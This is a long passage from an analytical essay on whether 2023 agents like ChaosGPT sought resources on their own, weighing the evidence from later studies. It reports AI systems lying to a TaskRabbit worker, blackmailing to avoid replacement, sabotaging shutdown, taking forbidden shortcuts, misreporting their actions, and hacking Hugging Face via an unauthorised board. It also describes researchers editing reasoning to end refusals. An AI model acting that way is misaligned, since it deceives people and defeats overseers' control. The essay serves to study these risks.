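| Replace the order with a clear ban | It stops | It depends on the character, since a rogue might ignore the ban | It depends on how much weight the agent gives the ban |

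Making the server useless is the most informative change, because only means-end reasoning predicts that the agent will then stop seeking it. Banning the server reveals less about why the agent acted, since an agent that recognizes a server would help may still obey the ban.

These explanations can all be true of the same run. Instruction and role play account for ChaosGPT's aim, but getting from that aim to using Twitter took some means-end reasoning. It therefore makes more sense to explain each step separately than to look for one explanation of the whole run.

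### The role-play argument

A month after the ChaosGPT videos, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) set out the case for role play. It points out that a chatbot's operator puts a hidden passage before each conversation that describes one of the speakers, for example as a helpful and polite assistant, so the most plausible continuation is whatever such a speaker would say next.

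The user's messages become part of the same text, so they can change the character. If a conversation starts to resemble a story about a machine under threat, the model can draw on many such stories, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. On their account, the chatbot was producing what people and fictional computers say when threatened, and had no survival instinct.

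"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser more than to an actor who has learned a part, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it is thinking of an object, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player has the chatbot generate that last answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never had one in mind. If ChaosGPT worked in the same way, reruns with the same prompt should produce a range of schemes, all suitable for a villain, but two videos are too few to check this.

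The argument fits ChaosGPT well, since the user explicitly described the character. It is weaker as a general explanation. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have learned only to continue text, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through further training. They acknowledge that it is unclear how such training affects their account, and they cite experiments in which some forms of it made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. A tendency that comes from training could appear in many conversations, whatever character the prompt describes.

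Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", so the helpful assistant is also a role. If every output is role play, no experiment could count against the role-play explanation. The narrower claim that a particular description in the prompt caused a particular action is easy to test, because researchers can delete the description and see whether the action still occurs.

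Shanahan and colleagues warned against taking comfort, as some people did, in the idea that ChaosGPT was only acting. An agent that can send email, post on social media or use a bank account can do real harm while playing a role. If it tricks someone into sending money, that person has still lost the money. ChaosGPT was harmless mainly because its user gave it little more than web search and a Twitter account.

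The reply is convincing about the danger, but it doesn't establish why an agent seeks resources, which matters for prevention. If the cause is a character in the prompt, a developer can train the model to refuse such roles. That training would help little against an agent that sought resources during a harmless task such as labelling birdsong, because its prompt would contain nothing to refuse.

### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

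Auto-GPT's format required the model to give reasons at every step, so a model that defaulted to a web search would still have produced reasons that suited the goal and the character. The reasons shown on screen in the 2023 videos therefore may not explain why the agent acted as it did.

Agents also misreport what they have done. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the controls meant to shut down a costly training job, then stated in its final report that it had avoided bypassing them. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The researchers caution that such mismatches do not by themselves establish deliberate deception. Still, if an agent's account of its actions can be wrong, its account of its motives deserves even less trust. The researchers treated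 written reasoning as "defeasible evidence", which other facts can overturn, and scored each run mainly by how the agent left the files and accounts.

Written reasoning can nevertheless affect what a model does next, even if it gives a poor account of why the model wrote it. In experiments for *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) edited an agent's reasoning when it refused a task. They replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue from there, which was usually enough to end the refusals. To find out whether a stated reason mattered, researchers have to change the reason, or the fact it refers to, and see whether the action changes too.

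### What a proper test needs

A test for unprompted resource-seeking has to meet at least five requirements:

1. The goal does not mention money, computing power, helpers or influence, and the prompt does not describe an ambitious character.
2. Getting one of these resources would help with the goal, and the agent has some way of getting it.
3. A control version is identical except that the resource is useless.
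4. The researchers run the agent many times, with several different goals.
5. They keep the full prompts, the model's outputs and a record of what the scaffold executed.

Tests need repeated runs because the behaviour may be rare. If an agent seeks a resource in 5 per cent of runs, a single run has a 95 per cent chance of missing it, and twenty independent runs still have about a 36 per cent chance. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. We therefore can't conclude from Corin's one log of Finance-GPT that such agents don't ask for funds.

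Selective posting causes the opposite error. Suppose that one run in a thousand produces a sinister plan and that ten thousand people each try the program once. About ten will have a sinister plan to post, and the rest will have ordinary results, such as recipes. Someone who sees only the posts can't estimate how common the behaviour is.

The 2023 episodes did not meet most of the conditions for distinguishing instrumental reasoning from instruction-following or role play. ChaosGPT's goals explicitly included power and resources. BabyAGI's paperclip goal included neither, but the agent had no way to acquire anything. None of the known runs had a control, and hardly anyone published complete logs.

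Researchers also need to separate ability from inclination. If an agent is inclined to acquire a server but cannot complete the sign-up page, its results will look the same as those of an agent with no such inclination. The professional tests of 2023 mostly measured ability.

### The Alignment Research Center and the TaskRabbit worker

The first of these tests took place before Auto-GPT existed. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, early access to GPT-4 to find out whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published with the model on 14 March 2023, describes the set-up. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language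 model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

This was much the same idea as Auto-GPT, but two weeks earlier and used by people who were looking for danger. ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating and acquiring resources. The finding was preliminary because ARC tested earlier versions of GPT-4 without training them further. The released model was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts.

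One example in the report became far more famous than the result. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. In many retellings, an AI decided by itself to recruit a human and then deceived him.

The fuller transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* makes it possible to separate the researchers' part from the model's.

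| Element | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The overall objective of replicating and adapting | The researchers |
| The plan to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee | The researchers |
| A TaskRabbit account, an email account, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with 250 dollars | The researchers |
| The wording of the job, the 20-dollar offer and the choice of worker | The model |
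| Operating the website | The model gave commands, and a researcher carried them out |
| The idea of asking the worker for help with a further CAPTCHA | A researcher |
| The excuse about poor eyesight | The model |

When the 2Captcha login page presented another puzzle, GPT-4 proposed giving it to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at reading images. The researcher deleted this proposal and wrote a new reasoning step, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. ARC Evals says it allowed such help at the time to explore abilities that the model didn't quite have. GPT-4 got the answer to a second puzzle too late, and the researcher stopped the run to avoid bothering the worker further.

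GPT-4 was therefore instructed to hire a helper and to use money, but nothing in the published part of the prompt called for it to lie. It wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, which looks like means-end reasoning on a small scale. Role play could also explain the lie, since a customer called Mary Brown would naturally deny being a robot. ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of the initial prompt, and OpenAI noted that the model gave its reasons "when prompted to reason out loud", so we can't tell from the transcript which explanation is right.

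A recent retelling, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), acknowledges "heavy human scaffolding" but concludes that GPT-4 was fully capable of getting humans to do things for it. One willing worker, whom GPT-4 was paying, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The exchange does show that GPT-4 could improvise a plausible lie at the right moment, and that ability was worrying whatever produced it.

### Twelve tasks for four agents

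Kinniment and colleagues belonged to the same group, which by then had changed its name from ARC Evals to METR. They used stricter rules for their 2023 study and did not help agents that got stuck. They built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder ones included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server and tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a university password.

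Nine of the 48 runs succeeded completely, all on four of the easier tasks. Kinniment and colleagues judged that the agents were far from able to survive and spread without human help. They thought casual users of these models, who would have included most people running Auto-GPT that spring, were highly unlikely to come close to building an agent that could.

Many of the failures resemble Auto-GPT's. Agents got stuck in loops, invented results and started sub-agents without giving them the passwords they needed. In the phishing task, the most capable run lasted more than a hundred actions. The agent researched the wrong person, built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

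These agents sought resources because the researchers prompted them to. The GPT-4 agents' "ultimate goal" was to gain and keep control of as many resources as possible, and the Claude agent was also instructed to survive as long as possible. The researchers also overrode refusals, including ten in the phishing run. This was sensible in a study of ability, but it means the results can't show what the models would have chosen to do.

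The Claude agent was not good at keeping itself running. Its task was to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a crash. To check its work, it tried to stop the scaffold with a command that would have ended its own run in a real installation, but the scaffold on that machine was only simulated. An agent must identify what it depends on before it can protect it, and this agent had not identified the scaffold as something its run depended on.

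### Tests of inclination in 2025

As models became more capable, researchers turned to what the models choose to do. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, tests whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test set, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that cover a model evading shutdown, hacking, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims and deceiving people. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and the main result is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

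Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the tasks to sixteen versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in training. The share was 25.0 per cent before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and 38.2 per cent after an intermediate stage of training. It peaked at 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the finished model. The figure should have kept rising if rewarding success steadily taught models to seek power.

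The decline is a difference of only ten answers out of 76 between the first version tested and the finished model, counting answers above the threshold. Each answer accounts for 1.3 percentage points. The average score fell from 0.303 to 0.224. Near the peak, a second scoring model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which could have distorted the comparison if later versions reasoned for longer.

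InstrumentalEval mostly measures what models write about a described situation, so role play is a serious alternative explanation. Alparslan and colleagues classified 41 of the 76 prompts as having a harmful tone and 44 as presenting humans as an obstacle. These and related features of the wording explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The decline during training remained after a statistical correction for harmful tone, so tone is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers point out that a high score does not show that the model has a corresponding goal.

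Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere had 16 leading models work as email agents for fictional companies. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers gave the models only harmless business goals and tested how the models acted when they faced replacement or when the company changed direction. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

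The best-known scenario first appeared in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. In the scenario, emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports similar blackmail of a fictional executive across the models tested.

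Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, so simple obedience does not explain the threats. The threats are consistent with instrumental convergence, because the secret gave the model useful leverage. But a machine facing shutdown that finds a compromising email is also a familiar thriller premise, so the models may have been playing a role. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the models' behaviour in this study changed with how aware they were of being tested, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

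### Shutdown and unclear instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. A typical trial gave the model simple problems to solve, then warned it that the computer was about to shut down. Several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the problems. How often they did so varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow the shutdown.

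According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found in 2025 that unclear instructions could explain much of the resistance to shutdown that might suggest a survival instinct. The model had been told to solve problems and also to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to allow the shutdown, it complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they added that this took priority over everything else, it complied in every run, even if they said that a newer model would replace it.

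They also scheduled the shutdown for after the task ended, and again the model always complied. An agent that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted then too. This result is strong evidence against a survival instinct, at least in this setting.

This result is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only because it could not go on playing, so it would have no such reason to resist after its last game. A model that evades shutdown while it has problems left to solve, and accepts it afterwards, behaves much like that robot. But the model also stopped resisting as soon as its instructions were clear, and the theory is frightening mainly because of agents that would continue to resist. It is not yet known whether a sentence in the prompt will still be enough to prevent resistance in more capable agents with longer tasks.

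### The choice of a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices*, published in May 2026, comes closest to meeting the requirements for a proper test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent's team is short of budget, and the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down. It can scale back services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to submit a training job before a deadline and can use a privileged account that nobody has assigned to it.

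The prompts did not mention the shortcuts or describe a ruthless character. The agents had to use policy documents, logs and software tools to find out what was possible. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions of every task, for 1,680 runs in all. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1 per cent).

The table gives the results for each version. The counts in the first and last rows are published, and the others follow from the published differences and the total.

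| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| The same, with stakes described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

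The two versions with a permitted shortcut provide the control that the 2023 episodes lacked. The agents had permission to take the shortcut in both, so if they were simply obeying instructions, they should have taken it about equally often. They took it 17 times when it was useful and once when it was useless, so usefulness evidently affected the choice. Dramatic language had no such effect, although it might have if the model had mainly been acting out a crisis.

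Blocking the official procedure increased use of the forbidden shortcut the most, by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. In one such run, the model GLM-5.1 scaled back its services but was still 500 credits short, so it took them from another team, writing that finance would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In most runs, the models did not take the shortcut, even when they had no other way to finish the task.

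Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 positive runs and confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a document that set out the limits. These agents were trying to finish a job and took the shortcut when they met an obstacle. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user.

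The behaviour also varied widely between models. The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. If the tendency were common to intelligent agents in general, we would expect more uniform behaviour, unless training had suppressed it in only some models. The study can't show whether that happened.

This also differs somewhat from an agent asking for a second computer when nobody has mentioned hardware, because the budget task was about a shortage of money from the start and the researchers had made a working transfer tool available. Some of the seven shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, are only loosely related to resources. The study supports the idea that current models sometimes take a resource because it is useful for the task at hand, but it does not establish that agents with very different final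 goals converge on the same resources.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and others that looked for self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings. It found low rates, but they were very sensitive to prompt snippets that encouraged the model to act as an independent agent. Auto-GPT's standard prompt gave such encouragement by telling every agent to make its decisions without help from the user.

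### How far ability has moved

For some time after 2023, the agents' incompetence remained a good reason not to worry about their motives. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company tested GPT-4o on tasks needed for copying itself and acquiring resources, such as installing a language model on a rented server. The model completed some steps but none of the tasks in 100 trials.

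METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 270 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are no longer long enough. The tasks are mostly technical and have clear criteria for success, so the figures do not mean that an agent can run a business for two days, but it is no longer safe to assume that an agent will stall on a sign-up page.

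In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days hacking Hugging Face, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning at OpenAI for six days and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

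With ChaosGPT, outsiders had two edited videos and some tweets, and they still don't know for certain which model wrote the text.

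## How the episodes changed public and expert fears

ChaosGPT had only 19 followers and two tweets when Vice published the first report on it. Later articles reported nearly 6,000 followers (Decrypt, a technology news site), more than 7,000 (IFLScience) and about 10,000 (Dupré's article on the second video). The first video had over 119,000 views within a week, according to Know Your Meme. On 29 April 2023, the story reached Wikipedia's front page.

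Press coverage probably brought in most of the agent's 10,000 followers, so the total is weak evidence that the agent itself succeeded at gaining influence, one of the goals its user had set. The coverage also gave the agent more comments to analyse. Its second plan began with analysing the comments on its earlier tweets, and an account with 19 followers gets few. The tweets were only modestly popular. In their first week, the one about the Tsar Bomba got over 160 likes and the one about eliminating humanity got over 400.

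### What changed in the retelling

An accurate description of ChaosGPT was available from the start. According to the text under the YouTube video, it was a modified version of Auto-GPT that used OpenAI's official API. Vice's report began with a user who had given an open-source program a set of goals.

The New York Post wrongly described Auto-GPT as OpenAI's program. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* repeated the error and credited the Post. Fox News also wrote of "OpenAI's Auto-GPT", although the caption under its screenshot described the relationship correctly. The mistake may have come from shortening "Auto-GPT using the official OpenAI API" until OpenAI seemed to own the program.

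Other articles portrayed ChaosGPT as a character. On 12 April, Eliaçık (2023), in *Meet ChaosGPT*, called it a malicious chatbot and "the evil cousin of ChatGPT". Das (2023) made the same comparison that day in *Meet ChatGPT’s evil cousin ChaosGPT, who wants to bomb humans into oblivion*. BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity* described the bot as looking for allies.

| Outlet or writer | What readers learned | What the record supports |
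|---|---|---|
| Fox News | ChaosGPT was a modified version of OpenAI's Auto-GPT | Richards wrote Auto-GPT, and OpenAI supplied the language model |
| IFLScience | Auto-GPT was a large language model | Auto-GPT was a scaffold that called a language model |
| Eliaçık | ChaosGPT was a separate chatbot with hostile intentions | A user gave Auto-GPT a villain's description and five goals |
| Das | A "vindictive" version of ChatGPT wanted to rule humanity | The user had asked for global dominance |
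| BGR | The bot sought an alliance of AIs against humanity | It asked a GPT-3.5 helper to research weapons, and the helper refused |

The mistake about ownership affected whom people would blame. An outside developer wrote Auto-GPT, including its setting for running unsupervised, so the question for OpenAI was what it should let customers do with its models. People who thought OpenAI had written the program could blame the company for releasing that setting. BGR also gave OpenAI too much credit by attributing safety protections to "OpenAI's base Auto-GPT programming". Auto-GPT's standard prompt contained little more than advice to avoid legal trouble, so the helper's refusal most likely came from the model's training.

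Most of these articles made clear how little had happened. Fox News reported that the plans had gone no further than a few tweets, and IFLScience called the attempts "pretty laughable". Several also mentioned that a user had set the goals, but usually further down, while the headlines described what the bot wanted. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought that an AI had developed a wish to kill people, which the run gave no reason to believe.

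### Whether public opinion moved

ChaosGPT appeared amid other alarming news about AI. In March, soon after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, announced that he had left Google and began warning about the technology.

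There was a lot of other AI news in those weeks. Mathew Ingram's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news*, published in CJR on 13 April 2023, covered a Belgian man's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented about a law professor, faked pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, and the open letter, which by then had more than 20,000 signatures. It did not include ChaosGPT, which was at the height of its fame that week.

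The official responses that Ingram listed had little to do with runaway agents either. Italy had banned ChatGPT over alleged privacy violations. The Biden administration was considering rules because of worries about discrimination and harmful information.

The Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in August 2023, up from 38 per cent in December 2022. All the events above happened between those surveys, and many people first tried ChatGPT in the same months, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them. At a Yale summit, 42 per cent of the chief executives polled agreed that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11*. That poll came after Hinton's warnings, and one poll can't show whether opinion had changed.

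Neither result isolates the effect of the agents, which is essentially unmeasured. Comparing people who had heard of ChaosGPT with people who had not would not have isolated it either, because those who follow AI news closely would also have heard of the open letter. Fox News even mentioned the letter at the end of its ChaosGPT article. A good test would have shown the ChaosGPT story to a random half of a group and then asked everyone the same questions. A second version of the story, with the user's instructions at the top, could have shown whether leaving out the user affected people's answers.

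### What experts thought the agents could do

Specialists mostly agreed that the agents of April 2023 were not dangerous yet. They disagreed about what the agents would turn into.

Etzioni's most immediate worry was runaway bills, but he also told Kahn that agents were potentially much more powerful than the models inside them and that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control". Kahn added that agents able to write and run code could be used for fraud, cyberattacks or automatically spreading false information, and that a careless user's agent might buy something by mistake. All of these dangers can arise when a malicious or careless person uses a competent agent, even if the agent has no aims of its own.

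Sarah Constantin, a writer on technology, doubted that such programs were agents in the sense that matters for extinction. Zvi summarised her argument at length. She accepted that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten humanity's existence and would be very hard to stop. But in her view, such a system needs two things that nobody was close to building:

- a causal model of the world, so that it can work out what would happen if it did something new
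- a goal that survives changes in how the system describes the world, so that it goes on pursuing the same thing after learning that its old concepts were wrong

She did not expect such a system in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. Agents like Auto-GPT were at best a much weaker version of it.

Zvi agreed that Auto-GPT lacked a robust goal and thought this might be a fatal weakness, but he disagreed about how hard it would be to fix. He expected years of tinkering by "the whole internet" to produce better scaffolds that would keep an agent on its goal about as well as people keep to theirs. He also couldn't see how a model's picture of the world could keep improving without coming to include causes. His main objection was that a working agent would be enormously valuable, so people would keep trying to solve these problems, whereas Constantin thought the financial incentives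 to do so were not so strong.

The loops and distractions in that spring's logs fit Constantin's description. But failures of early programs can't show whether the missing abilities are hard to build, which was the point of disagreement. METR's measurements show that agents have since become far better at long technical tasks, which favours Zvi's view that the weaknesses could be fixed. That progress doesn't refute Constantin's forecast, which was about a much more powerful kind of system.

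### Weak agents now or strong agents later

Zvi also argued that it was good that people were building agents so early. His reasoning went like this:

1. The safest course might be to keep language models as tools that answer questions and have no goals.
2. That would work only if people refrained from wrapping models in code that turns them into agents, and they had just shown that they would not.
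3. Agents are therefore coming in any case, and the open question is how capable the underlying models will be when they arrive.
4. If people start with weak models, agents improve gradually, and early accidents serve as warnings while there is still time to respond.
5. If people wait, somebody will one day put a scaffold around a very strong model, and the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

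He called the situation in the last step an "agent overhang", meaning a build-up of ability that a simple program could suddenly release.

The early agents could also be shut off, which supports his view. Almost all of them sent their model calls to OpenAI, which could have blocked a user's key. An agent would have had to get around OpenAI before it could survive on its own. Nathan Benaich, a London investor in AI companies, told Kahn that agents might later run on free, open-source models as capable as GPT-4. No single company could shut those off, so it would be better to learn about agents before that happened.

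The argument has two weak points. First, work on weak agents also produces tools that stronger ones will use, so it may bring forward the danger it is supposed to reveal. Second, a warning helps only if people take it seriously, and an agent that announces the end of humanity and then tweets to 19 people may lead its audience to treat such agents as a joke. When the ChaosGPT video appeared in Auto-GPT's chat group, a user commented, "This is not funny." Vice's reporter quoted the remark and disagreed, at least for the time being.

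Zvi seems to have seen this problem, because he wanted people to decide in advance what would alarm them and to run deliberate experiments. He proposed telling an agent in an online game to collect as much gold as possible. The instructions would not mention taking over the game world, since "that would be cheating", but taking over would be the best way to get the gold. He suggested a game such as Eve Online, in which players can pay for extra accounts with money earned in the game. An agent could buy more accounts, use them to earn more, and perhaps shut out competing players.

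This experiment would have been a much better test of instrumental convergence than ChaosGPT, whose user asked for power directly. The goal was gold, and the agent would have had to discover that extra accounts were a means of getting it. Zvi pointed out that the experiment would not be fully contained, because an agent that could win by persuading human players might also persuade them to act outside the game. He wasn't worried about this with the models of 2023.

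He also published a long list of predictions and expected to change his mind about many of them by the end of May. Few had dates, but some are specific enough to check for accuracy.

| Zvi's prediction, April 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In the short term, agents will stay severely limited, with no string of major incidents or achievements | Correct |
| Important economic effects will start with models at about the level of GPT-4.5, or in something like a year if those take long | Partly correct: GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, around the time coding agents became useful, but one year was too short |
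| By the end of 2023, some agents will be loose on the internet with no way for people to control them or shut them down | No known case |
| Game worlds full of language-model characters will appear within months, with a popular one within the year and many in 2024 | Early experiments appeared, but no major hit |

He was right about the limits of the technology but expected its consequences too early. His prediction about uncontrolled agents failed because the agents were not robust, as he had said elsewhere in the same post. METR's tests later in 2023 also suggested this. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than three years after he wrote, was much closer to the kind of warning he had in mind.

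### Hinton's worry about subgoals

Hinton's warnings in May 2023 are the clearest link between the agents and a leading expert's public fears. In an MIT Technology Review interview published on 2 May, he described the ability to create subgoals as the next development in intelligent machines and worried that someone would apply it to an immoral purpose such as war. The journalist then gave BabyAGI and AutoGPT as examples of tiny steps in that direction, but did not quote Hinton on them.

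Fortune (2023) reported that in another interview that week, Hinton told the BBC it would be a nightmare scenario if a "bad actor" let robots create their own subgoals. He said it was hard to see how anyone could prevent bad actors from using AI for bad things.

Hinton's account is close to Omohundro's. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton said that people have built-in motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, but AI does not. His "big worry" was that sooner or later "someone will wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals", and that an AI with this ability would quickly realise that gaining more control is a very good subgoal because it helps with other goals.

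In this argument, a person first gives the system the ability to set subgoals, and the system then works out for itself that control is useful. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI are good evidence for the first step. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, hobbyists had written and given away programs that told a model to break goals into smaller tasks. The logs contain almost no evidence for the second step. BabyAGI produced dozens of subgoals, but only because a prompt required them.

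It is unclear whether the agents influenced Hinton. He noted that versions of ChatGPT could already create subgoals, so he did not need BabyAGI to make his case. His fears about bad actors and his argument about control did not depend on Auto-GPT either.

### ChaosGPT as a textbook case

ChaosGPT became an example of misuse in the literature on AI risk. Within weeks, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, described it as an instance of the "unilateralist's curse". The term describes situations in which any one of many people can take a harmful step without the others' agreement, so the outcome depends on the most reckless or malicious of them.

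A little arithmetic shows why this matters for a widely available program. If each user has a chance *p* of giving a catastrophic order, and *n* users decide independently, the chance that at least one of them gives it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If only one user in a million would tell an agent to destroy humanity, the chance that somebody does is about 63 per cent with a million users and over 99.99 per cent with ten million. These numbers are invented, but ChaosGPT's quick appearance supports the general point that somebody is likely to do it when there are enough users. Zvi drew the same lesson, answering the old question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity with "humans are going to tell it to do that".

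In June 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, and two colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey for general readers. They sorted the risks by cause:

| Source of risk | Type of cause |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional |
| AI race, in which competitors cut corners | Environmental or structural |
| Organizational risks, such as accidents | Accidental |
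| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI |

ChaosGPT is rightly classed as malicious use, because a person supplied the harmful intention. The wording in the Center for AI Safety's online summary is less precise. It presents ChaosGPT in a passage about malicious people who "intentionally create rogue AIs with dangerous goals", so "rogue" covers both an agent that did what its user asked and one that escapes its makers' control.

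The summary also makes the run sound more successful than it was. It describes ChaosGPT as having "recruited other AIs", but the only known attempt ended in a refusal. It names GPT-4 as the model, which is uncertain, and places the run a month after GPT-4's launch, but the gap was 22 days. None of this undermines the argument about misuse, which depends only on somebody having made the request.

### Two lessons that were easy to confuse

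People took two lessons from the agents of 2023. One was that language models develop dangerous aims when they act over many steps. The other was that people will give models dangerous aims, and that scaffolds turn the models' output into actions. Both can be summarized as "an AI tried to destroy humanity", but they call for different precautions. If models develop the aims, developers need to change how they train and test models, and even users who intend no harm are at risk. If people supply the aims, it matters more who has access, which requests a model refuses and which commands a scaffold can carry out.

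The episodes show what goals people will give agents. ChaosGPT's user wrote its goals, and Auto-GPT's developers suggested the goal of getting rich. The scaffold also played a small part, because without it the model could only have written about searching for weapons, not run the search. The episodes provide almost no evidence about the models' own tendencies.

Better evidence for that lesson existed elsewhere, even in April 2023. The same issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that covered ChaosGPT also described a study in which language models played text-based games and often behaved in deceptive or power-seeking ways. According to the newsletter, systems trained to achieve goals may learn that the end justifies the means. The study is imperfect evidence because the games rewarded ruthlessness, but its models, unlike ChaosGPT, had not been told to act as villains.

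Zvi raised a possibility between these two. He expected users to give agents well-meant instructions, such as to end world hunger or to deliver coffee at eight every morning no matter what. He thought a powerful agent could best follow such instructions by taking control. This is the original worry about instrumental convergence, but no clear example of it appeared in spring 2023.

Some researchers saw reasons for optimism in the same programs. Seth Herd, in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023), expected scaffolds to quickly make language models more capable, but thought the resulting agents might be easier to keep in line with human wishes, because people can give them goals in ordinary language and read much of their planning in English. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini went further in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential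 Catastrophe* (2023), which compared language agents with systems that learn their goals from rewards. A designer can easily reward the wrong thing, or the system can learn a goal that only resembles the intended one. In either case the goal is stored in numbers that nobody can read, whereas a language agent's goals and plans are written down as sentences.

ChaosGPT shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Anyone watching the video could read the agent's goals and its planned next steps, which isn't possible with most machine-learning systems. But readable goals protect against a system that misunderstands its user, and ChaosGPT's user deliberately gave it destructive goals, if only as a stunt. The argument also assumes that the agent follows its written plan. That assumption is less safe than it was in 2023, because agents in later experiments misreported their own actions.

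### The question returns on Moltbook

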